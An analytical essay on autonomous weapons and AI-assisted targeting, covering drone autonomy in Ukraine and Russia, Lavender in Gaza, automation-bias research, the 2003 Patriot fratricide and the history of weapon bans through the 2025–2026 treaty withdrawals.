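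People can choose targets carefully even when they decide long before the strike. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones by lorry to several Russian airbases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, followed a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. The planners knew which bases they were attacking, and military aircraft on an airfield are hard to mistake for anything civilian. An operator who sends a drone to look for lorries on a supply road knows much less about what it will hit.

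#### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells an account that the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist of an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in about 2024. He said the team programmed ten quadcopters before launch, then had no video from them or connection to them as they flew towards Russian positions. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. By his account, people later flew other drones to the site and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

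If the account is accurate, this is the clearest case in which people had no part in choosing individual targets. They chose only the place and the time of launch. Drones that attack everything they see would also attack a wounded soldier, so the legality of the mission would have depended almost entirely on who was in the area. But the account comes from one person in the drone industry, and UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence of such killings. CSIS interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers and found no full autonomy on the battlefield, though it could easily have missed a trial with ten drones.

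The Ukrainian ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to make the final check on targets. But CSIS found that Ukraine had no official definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, a unit may not know whether having a weapon search a square on the map breaks the rule.

#### Air defence

Ukraine has automated air defence further than most of its attacks on the ground. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that an interceptor drone shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with software carrying out 95 per cent of the process, from launch to destruction, and the operator clicking once. The defence minister at the time announced the 95 per cent figure, which measures only how much of the work was automated, so a person still took the step that matters most in law if the click authorised the attack.

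This case fits the baseline because ships have fired automatically at missiles for decades and the interceptor's target carried no crew. It provides little evidence about whether people are losing control over attacks on other people.

### What Russia's drones can do

Ukrainian officers are the main source on autonomy in Russian weapons. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of the Ukrainian air force, says Russia has fitted its jet-powered Geran-4 drones with machine vision that can recognise and track certain objects. He also thinks Russia uses AI to plan its raids, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. In late September 2026, a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. The attack does not prove that software chose the locomotive, and Cherevashenko says the extent of Russian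 AI use is hard to assess.

Rob Lee, an American military analyst, told the BBC in December that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*. He said automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Errors matter more over a city than over a trench, because most vehicles and buildings in a city are civilian. Lee did not say which steps of an attack, if any, a Russian operator still controls.

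### Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza the main dispute concerns a list of suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war the system had marked up to 37,000 people, a number that depended on how high a score the army required.

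One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample check that about 10 per cent of the people marked had been marked by mistake. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. Checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. These totals only illustrate the scale, since the army did not attack everyone on the list and other officers may have worked at a different pace.

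The Israeli army rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to see whether it meets the legal definitions.

Both accounts describe software that organises information about individuals and analysts who check it, but they differ mainly on how thorough the check was. The officers said it could be little more than a formality, while the army said it was a real examination. Six insiders' descriptions of the system are fairly good evidence that the practice existed, but the figure of 20 seconds is weaker evidence of how common it was. If the officers are right, people had less time to decide and also made broader decisions, because whoever set the required score decided for thousands of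 people at once. People remained part of the process, and ordinary aircraft and bombs carried out the attacks.

Much less is public about Maven, the American system that connects sensor data, weapons and software for military staffs. JURIST reports that Louis Mosley, who runs the British and European business of Maven's maker, Palantir, called the system "instrumental" to the American war effort against Iran in 2026. Palantir sells the system, and his remark does not show what Maven did in any attack. It might have sorted satellite images, ranked targets or tracked supplies. If it sorted images or ranked targets, it could have left officers less time per target or freed time for checking.

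### Drones in Sudan

The UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, according to APR's *Killer robots*, an NPR report of 21 November 2026. The report calls the drones used in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza "semi-autonomous" and says humans still control them. It does not explain what the drones in Sudan do by themselves.

The figure does not show who chose the targets, although it is sometimes used in arguments about autonomous weapons. An operator watching a market on a screen can attack it deliberately or through carelessness. If people did choose most of these targets, Sudan shows that human control alone does not protect civilians.

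### The cases by step of the attack

The table shows what people did and what machines did in each case. "Sure" refers to this division of work, not to whether the weapon was used.

| Case | Find and identify | Select | Approve | Strike | Change in the human role | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya | Operator or munition | Operator or munition | Unknown after launch | Munition, perhaps without a link | Perhaps dropped out | Low |
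| Target lock, Ukraine | Operator, often with software | Operator | Operator | Drone, if the link fails | Cannot always stop the attack | High |
| Search of a map square, Ukraine | Drone | Probably drone | Operator sends drone; later approval unclear | Drone | Earlier and more general | Medium |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | Drones | Drones | Nobody after launch | Drones | Dropped out | Low |
| Interceptor, Ukraine | Mostly software | Mostly software | Probably the operator's click | Interceptor | Fewer tasks, perhaps less time | Medium |
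| Geran and Molniya, Russia | Partly software | Unknown | Unknown | Drone | Unknown | Low |
| Lavender, Gaza | Software rates people | Officers set the required score | Officer, reportedly in 20 seconds | People, with ordinary weapons | Less time, more general | Medium |
| Maven, Iran | Software combines data | Unknown | Unknown | Other weapons | Unknown | Low |
| Drones, Sudan | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly remote operators | Drone | None shown | Low |

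Weapons may have attacked without any human involvement in two cases, Libya and Bakhmut, but the evidence for both is weak. There is better evidence that people have less time to decide, make more general decisions, or lose the chance to stop an attack in its last seconds. A ban on weapons that attack without any human involvement would not prevent most of these changes.

### Evidence that people are still in control

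NPR reported from Geneva on 16 November 2026 that AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza "are still controlled remotely by humans", according to WGCU. Five days later, NPR said humans were in control "for now", though "very remotely". Both reports are summaries by a journalist covering a conference, not investigations of particular strikes. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, also told Business Insider that all systems on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator, for example to identify a target.

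Robots without soldiers nearby can also look more independent than they are. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with ground robots and drones alone. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that in a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered all the ground robots remotely.

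Some technical changes give people more control. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that the enemy cannot jam, so the operator can see and steer until impact. Such drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Armed forces can evidently overcome jamming without handing the end of an attack to software. But the cable limits how far a drone can fly, so it helps little with long-range strikes.

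Russia has found another way to stay in contact with attack drones at long range. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian drones with cameras and mesh networks, which let the drones relay radio signals to one another. A drone that once flew to fixed coordinates can now show an operator the streets below on its way to a target in Kyiv. This probably lets a person decide later and more specifically what to strike, but it has not made the attacks safer for the people in those streets.

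On a larger scale, the shift from artillery to drones may also have let people in Ukraine decide more about each strike. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones now account for more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). A gunner fires at coordinates and often never sees who is there, whereas a drone pilot usually watches one vehicle or one soldier until the strike. Last-stage autonomy and area searches reverse part of that gain.

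How much humans decide could change quickly. Zelenskyy thinks AI may already be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). Ukraine needs weapons and money, which gives him a reason to stress the danger, but he also receives better information about both armies than most outsiders do.

### What secrecy leaves unknown

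Nobody can tell from a video whether a person or a program chose the target. Kallenborn wrote in the article on Libya that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage may show that a drone carried a chip for target recognition, but not whether the chip was in use or whether the radio link still worked.

The people who know have reasons to slant their accounts. A manufacturer gains customers if its drone seems intelligent. A defence ministry that relies on foreign support has a reason to stress that humans decide. Officers tend to describe the enemy's machines as more advanced, which helps explain their own losses and justify new spending. The most credible statements go against the speaker's interest, such as Cherevashenko's admission that he cannot measure Russian AI use.

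Ukraine probably has data that could answer part of the question. Its units earn points for verified drone strikes and can exchange them for equipment, so somebody examines the evidence for each hit. The ministry could in principle report how many of these strikes used AI guidance and how often the drone had already lost its link to the operator. These records would not show how often drones struck the wrong vehicle, because units have little reason to submit such cases.

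There is no published figure for how often officers rejected the software's proposals in the Gaza and Iran wars. Lavender's reported error rate is also hard to judge, because the Israeli army has not published the error rate of lists that analysts compiled by hand. If those lists were wrong 15 per cent of the time, the software improved the average list, and the harm came from using it to mark far more people. If they were wrong 2 per cent of the time, the software made each strike more likely to hit the wrong person.

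## Whether human approval of a strike amounts to a human decision

A rule that a human must approve each attack does little if officers almost never reject what software proposes. Automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can let a wrong strike go ahead. Officers can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They may then pass over a valid target or ignore a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian.

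### What a reviewer adds

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones lets 70 through, and one who catches 80 per cent lets 20 through. But the catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects three proposals in ten at random will also catch about 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The table therefore also shows how many correct proposals each reviewer rejects, again using invented figures.

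| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets rejected | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects 30% at random | 70 | 270 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of wrong targets, rejects 2% of right ones | 70 | 18 | 7.4% |
| Catches 80% of wrong targets, rejects 5% of right ones | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |

Refusing proposals at random reduces the number of strikes, but one strike in ten is still wrong. To lower that error rate, a reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes wrong proposals from right ones, and enough time to look for it. An officer who sees only the software's label and score lacks that evidence, however conscientious she is.

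An approval amounts to a human decision, in the sense that matters to people near the target, when the reviewer would have refused if the evidence had been against the strike. In law, an officer who approves everything has also made decisions and remains accountable for them. But investigators hold her to account only after the strike, so accountability protects nobody unless the prospect of it makes her check more carefully beforehand.

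### Automation bias in the cockpit

The classic experiment on automation bias involved no weapons. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who worked in a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, eighty students steered with a joystick, tracked their position on a map and watched four gauges for more than an hour. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

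Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although their instruments showed the opposite, and only one student followed none of them. The students often failed to check the aid even though they doubted it. On average, they guessed that it was right about 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

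Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the other students where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. In the NASA report, students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed, although the abstract of the 1999 article stresses that they did better. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have done more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five.

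Such a count treats all errors as equal, which would be wrong for targeting. Missing a gauge in a simulator harms no one, but one strike on a bus full of civilians may be worse than missing many enemy lorries. The unannounced events also have a dangerous parallel in war, where an officer used to software that warns of civilians near a target may take the absence of a warning as proof that there are none.

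Professionals make these mistakes too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flights, the organisers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, reporting on the same study, found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer's honest statement that she checked a target is therefore weak evidence that she did.

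### Experiments with military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy. They then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

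People with the least familiarity with AI had a 19 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 29 per cent at middling familiarity and fell to 22 per cent at the highest level. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Reviewers who can do the task unaided therefore probably depend less on the machine.

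Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimates 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, whether a person or an algorithm, was described as extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust advice.

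Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right AI advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds included AI advice, which gives roughly 520 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the right advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The researchers concede that they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

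The cadets were not yet officers, and AI became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. The test also left out the errors people make when a system fails to warn them, which were common in the flight simulator.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting because it used a replica of a military decision-support system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reposted in *AI for Military Support*, concludes that trust in military AI varies with people's predispositions, how much they think is at stake and what information the interface shows. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from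 human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that people who approve strikes simply defer to machines, although Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study. But how willing officers are to approve strikes doesn't show how well they can spot the wrong ones. A hesitant officer may refuse good and bad proposals alike, as the random reviewer does in the table. An explanation that makes her less hesitant helps only if it also makes her better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

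The cockpit and military results may both be right, because the conditions differed. For more than an hour, the students used an aid that was right 94 per cent of the time while they also had to steer. Participants in the aircraft test gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which probably protected them. An officer who receives a list of targets from software sees the machine's answer first. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Soldiers may well start out sceptical but check less after the software has been right for weeks.

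Less careful checking can still lead to fewer wrong strikes if the software is better. If better software makes only 10 errors in 1,000 and a bored reviewer catches 30 per cent of them, 7 wrong targets get through, compared with 20 when a careful reviewer works with the software in the table. Someone who cares only about results, as Heller does, would choose the better software. Human approval would then contribute very little, and a government could not honestly present it as the main safeguard.

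### The Patriot crews in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On the screen, it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

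People had approved the shot, and they had followed their rules of engagement. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), helps explain why their approval did not prevent the mistake:

- The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited longer, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.
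- The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on identifying false alarms or on the specific threats from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.
- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
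- The Tornado's identification system had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.

The crew did make a check, but it relied on the same signal as the software. The computer had classified the Tornado as hostile partly because it received no friendly reply, so when the crew's own query went unanswered, that seemed to confirm the computer's conclusion. A call to a headquarters that knew the Tornado's route could have revealed the error.

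The crew's trust was also partly rational, because they might have died if they had hesitated and the missile had been real. An officer reviewing a planned strike rarely takes such a risk by waiting.

US Central Command likewise concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy fighter during the invasion. Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths in the two accidents and describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made it worse.

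The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. A rule that simply required crews to distrust their computers would have made this accident more likely.

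### How automation narrowed the operator's task

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They trace such accidents to decades of automation, during which operators moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. They describe the operator's remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex". She must notice, within seconds, that a system that is usually right has misread something she cannot see for herself. Bode and Watts think the armed forces unintentionally set such operators up to fail.

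The accident studies cover only systems that had failed, so they cannot show how often supervision works. Air defence also leaves operators unusually little time, so the findings apply most directly to other defences that must react quickly. Part of the problem also arises in planned attacks. A reviewer who receives a finished target file from software has to find its doubtful parts herself, whereas an analyst who compiled the file by hand would already know them. The reviewer may also have only a few seconds, as reportedly happened with Lavender.

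Software can also filter out options before a commander sees them. A January commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. With filtering, an officer could check every proposal carefully and still not learn that the software had left out a military depot far from any houses.

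### When AI strengthens judgement

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know the situation around the target, and can question the system's output and abort an attack. Their proposal and the experiments together suggest that AI strengthens judgement when reviewers have enough time, independent information, an understanding of how the system fails, real freedom to refuse and a manageable workload. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others, and some would be easier to turn into legal rules.

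A fixed minimum time would be a crude rule, because one minute may be enough to compare a picture of a warship with a reference image but not to find out who lives in a house. A treaty could instead require enough time to complete set checks before approval, with a separate rule for defence against incoming missiles. It could also require reviewers to record their own assessment of some targets before they see the software's answer, as in the aircraft test.

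Independent information may matter even more than time, since an extra hour with the same data may reveal nothing new. Suppose software marks a house because phone records link it to a fighter. An officer who reads a summary of those records can see why the software chose the house, but not that the fighter has sold the phone. Recent video of a family in the courtyard might raise doubts. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people avoid automation bias best when the design makes them verify the output independently. Overly simple or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A rule requiring at least one source the software did not use for every strike would be fairly clear to engineers and officers, though it would slow some attacks.

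Training gives reviewers only limited help in understanding a system's failures. In another flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but did not notice more of the events that the aid had failed to announce. Crews of two did no better than people working alone, so a second signature on a strike order may add little. Alberdi (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, also warns that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about people who know a little about AI, a short introduction to it might even increase over-reliance. A law could still require armed forces to tell reviewers how often and in what situations the system fails, and to train them to handle false alarms, which Patriot crews had rarely practised.

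There is less evidence on freedom to refuse, because none of these experiments put participants under a commander who wanted more strikes. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors, although careful people may be more likely to feel that way. A treaty could require that no strike happens if the reviewer does nothing, and it could forbid approval quotas and punishment for reasonable refusals, but it could not give junior officers the courage to contradict their superiors. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the underlying problem to institutions that value speed and output over deliberation.

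A heavier workload lets more wrong targets through because there are more errors to catch and because the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. If a tenth of the software's proposed targets are wrong and she catches 80 per cent of those, 20 wrong targets get through when it proposes 1,000 and 60 when it proposes 3,000. If the faster pace also cuts her catch rate to 30 per cent, 210 get through. A rule could limit how many proposals each reviewer handles per shift, so an armed force that wanted more strikes would need more reviewers.

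Such a limit would not reduce the total number of strikes if the armed force hired enough people. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider this the deeper danger. In their example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day, or about 18,000 in a year. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces used to be restrained partly by their limited capacity. With AI, officers could review every target carefully and still destroy far more of a city. Shereshevsky suggests presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. He also presents the argument as theory, since nobody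 has shown how much less destruction there would have been without the software.

Existing rules hardly cover any of this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets. A treaty based on the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons would also need a separate clause on decision support. Under the 2023 political declaration, states should train personnel to mitigate automation bias. The Geneva expert group's May 2025 draft called for measures to detect and correct it, but an armed force could satisfy both texts with annual training alone.

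A more demanding rule would test the people and the software together. Before using a system, an armed force would hold an exercise in which it planted known wrong targets among the system's proposals. It would then count how many of these its reviewers caught and how many correct targets they rejected, which would reveal both excessive trust in the software and distrust of it. States could choose their own screens and procedures. Reviewers would probably be more alert in an exercise than months into a war, so the armed force would have to repeat the test during operations, with safeguards to prevent anyone from attacking a planted target.

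## When weapon bans have worked and when they have failed

Rules about reviewers and software protect people only if armed forces still follow them in war. The history of weapon bans shows that law can come in time and that limits can work even if the great powers don't accept them. It also helps explain why people in the treaty debate often say that neither is possible.

### Bullets, balloons and gas

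In the 1860s the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something as soft as a human body. An ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action, so the new one mainly made wounds worse. Russia called a conference, which produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The signatories agreed not to use exploding or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars with one another, a limit that still allowed artillery shells.

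During the First World War, however, airmen fired such bullets at airships because they could set the gas alight. States ignored the ban where it got in their way, but a narrower rule that hardly restricted them survived. The ICRC lists a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body as customary law.

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states banned the dropping of explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. The American delegate William Crozier had opposed a permanent ban because he thought better aircraft might hit military targets accurately and shorten wars. In 1907 some states renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference. France, Germany and Italy did not sign, Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and the third conference never met. The time limit had made agreement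 easier while states did not know how useful air power would be, but it also let them abandon the ban once they did. A moratorium on autonomous weapons, such as Arkin has supported, could end the same way.

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine to the enemy trenches. Germany could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile, although the Hague rules separately prohibited poison. Britain and France were soon using gas too. When a rule describes one way of delivering a weapon, armies have a reason to look for another. A ban on machines that "identify" their targets could be evaded in a similar way if a manufacturer claims that its product merely reacts to them.

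The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, however armies delivered it. Many states reserved the right to retaliate, so among those states it amounted to a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. They feared retaliation, and gas was hard to use because it drifted with the wind and forced troops to fight in masks.

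The 1925 Geneva Protocol restrained armies even though it came after gas had already caused mass casualties. It restrained them best where the enemy could retaliate. Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and it was not until the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention that a treaty banned possession as well as use and set up inspections. A ban on autonomous weapons that depended on retaliation in the same way would offer little protection to a poor country or to civilians under attack by their own government.

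### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

A naval treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when acting against merchant ships. A captain could not sink a merchant ship before bringing its passengers and crew to a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was near enough and the weather was good enough.

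A submarine is safe mainly because it is hidden. To follow the rules, it had to surface, where a merchant ship could ram it, fire on it or radio for help. It also had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue.

Every major naval power, including Germany, accepted these rules. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. In December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to wage unrestricted war on Japan. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules but did not base his sentence on those violations, in view of what the British and American navies had done.

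This case is the strongest evidence that a limit can fail even when all the great powers have joined it. The rule collapsed because it took away most of the weapon's advantage.

A rule that required an operator to supervise every drone by radio could have the same defect under heavy jamming, since the attacker could comply only by giving up the attack. The ICRC's proposal is less likely to have this problem because it requires supervision only as far as feasible. But its limits on time and area would still apply, and a commander losing a battle would be tempted to stretch them.

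### Blinding lasers and the value of acting early

By the early 1990s several countries were working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and accidents had shown that the beams could injure eyes. In 1995 the parties to the Geneva convention agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, though a Chinese company was already offering a portable laser weapon for sale. The United States, which had its own laser programmes, dropped its opposition only shortly before the conference.

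The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which limited what states had to give up. Armies kept their rangefinders and can still build lasers that destroy drones. The wording also left a gap, because a rangefinder can blind a person too, but no army is known to have routinely exploited it.

The ICRC considers the bans of 1868 and 1995 the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament because states acted before the weapons reached the battlefield. It draws this conclusion from two cases that turned out well. The balloon and gas bans of 1899 also came before the weapons were widely used, and both failed within sixteen years.

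The early bans that lasted covered weapons that armies could easily replace. Acting early probably helps, since no officers, factories or battle plans depend on the weapon yet. But these bans may have been both quick to agree and lasting because governments already expected little from the weapons. The history therefore supports acting early on autonomous weapons, but does not show that an early ban would survive once the weapons proved valuable.

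### Landmines and cluster munitions

States wrote their first rules for simple autonomous weapons in 1907. According to the ICRC, they agreed that contact mines at sea must become harmless when the user loses control of them. In 1980 and 1996 they tried similar restrictions for landmines, such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. Most states found these insufficient for mines triggered by people and banned such mines in 1997. Mines designed to be triggered by vehicles remain legal.

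Canada led the final talks on the landmine ban outside the forum where decisions require consensus. Norway did the same for a treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

The landmine treaty nevertheless changed a great deal. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, which held more than 55 million mines. Of the treaty's 162 parties, 157 report having no stocks. Since 1999, 32 parties have cleared all their known minefields.

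Stigma from the ban also restrained the United States, the largest military power outside it, for about two decades. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States did not produce new landmines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred them only to Ukraine, in 2024. This restraint was only a policy, so the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was able to reverse it in December 2025 with a memo that allows American forces to deploy landmines anywhere in the world. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the monitor's finding that American forces may have scattered mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. Those appear to have been anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban.

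Casualty figures are a poor test of the treaty, partly because they don't show how many people would have died without it. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the increase to newly laid mines, particularly in Myanmar, and to refugees returning to contaminated land in Syria. Those two countries, neither of which is a party to the treaty, account for half of the total. In many member countries, people still step on mines that soldiers laid long before the treaty. The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover.

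Cluster munitions are harder to reconcile with the view that stigma restrains states outside a treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions eliminated many of its members' stocks, but Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both fired the weapons since 2022 in Europe's largest war since 1945. The United States, also a non-member, began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

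Until 2025 no state had ever left either treaty. Five have done so since, and Lithuania has left both.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Regional threat, and need for a full range of weapons |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Greater military threat from Russia and Belarus |
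| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Defence needs as security deteriorates |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Greater military threat from Russia and Belarus |

Lithuania gave the fullest explanation for withdrawing, in the notice reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024). It had signed the cluster munitions treaty early, hoping that other states in the region would follow, but they had not. Russia, which the notice describes without naming, was using the weapon widely in Ukraine. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions and now wanted to be able to buy them. It also argued that newer models with self-destruct features leave fewer unexploded bombs. That resembles the argument that better autonomous weapons will spare civilians, and it suggests that technical progress can weaken a ban as well as make one necessary.

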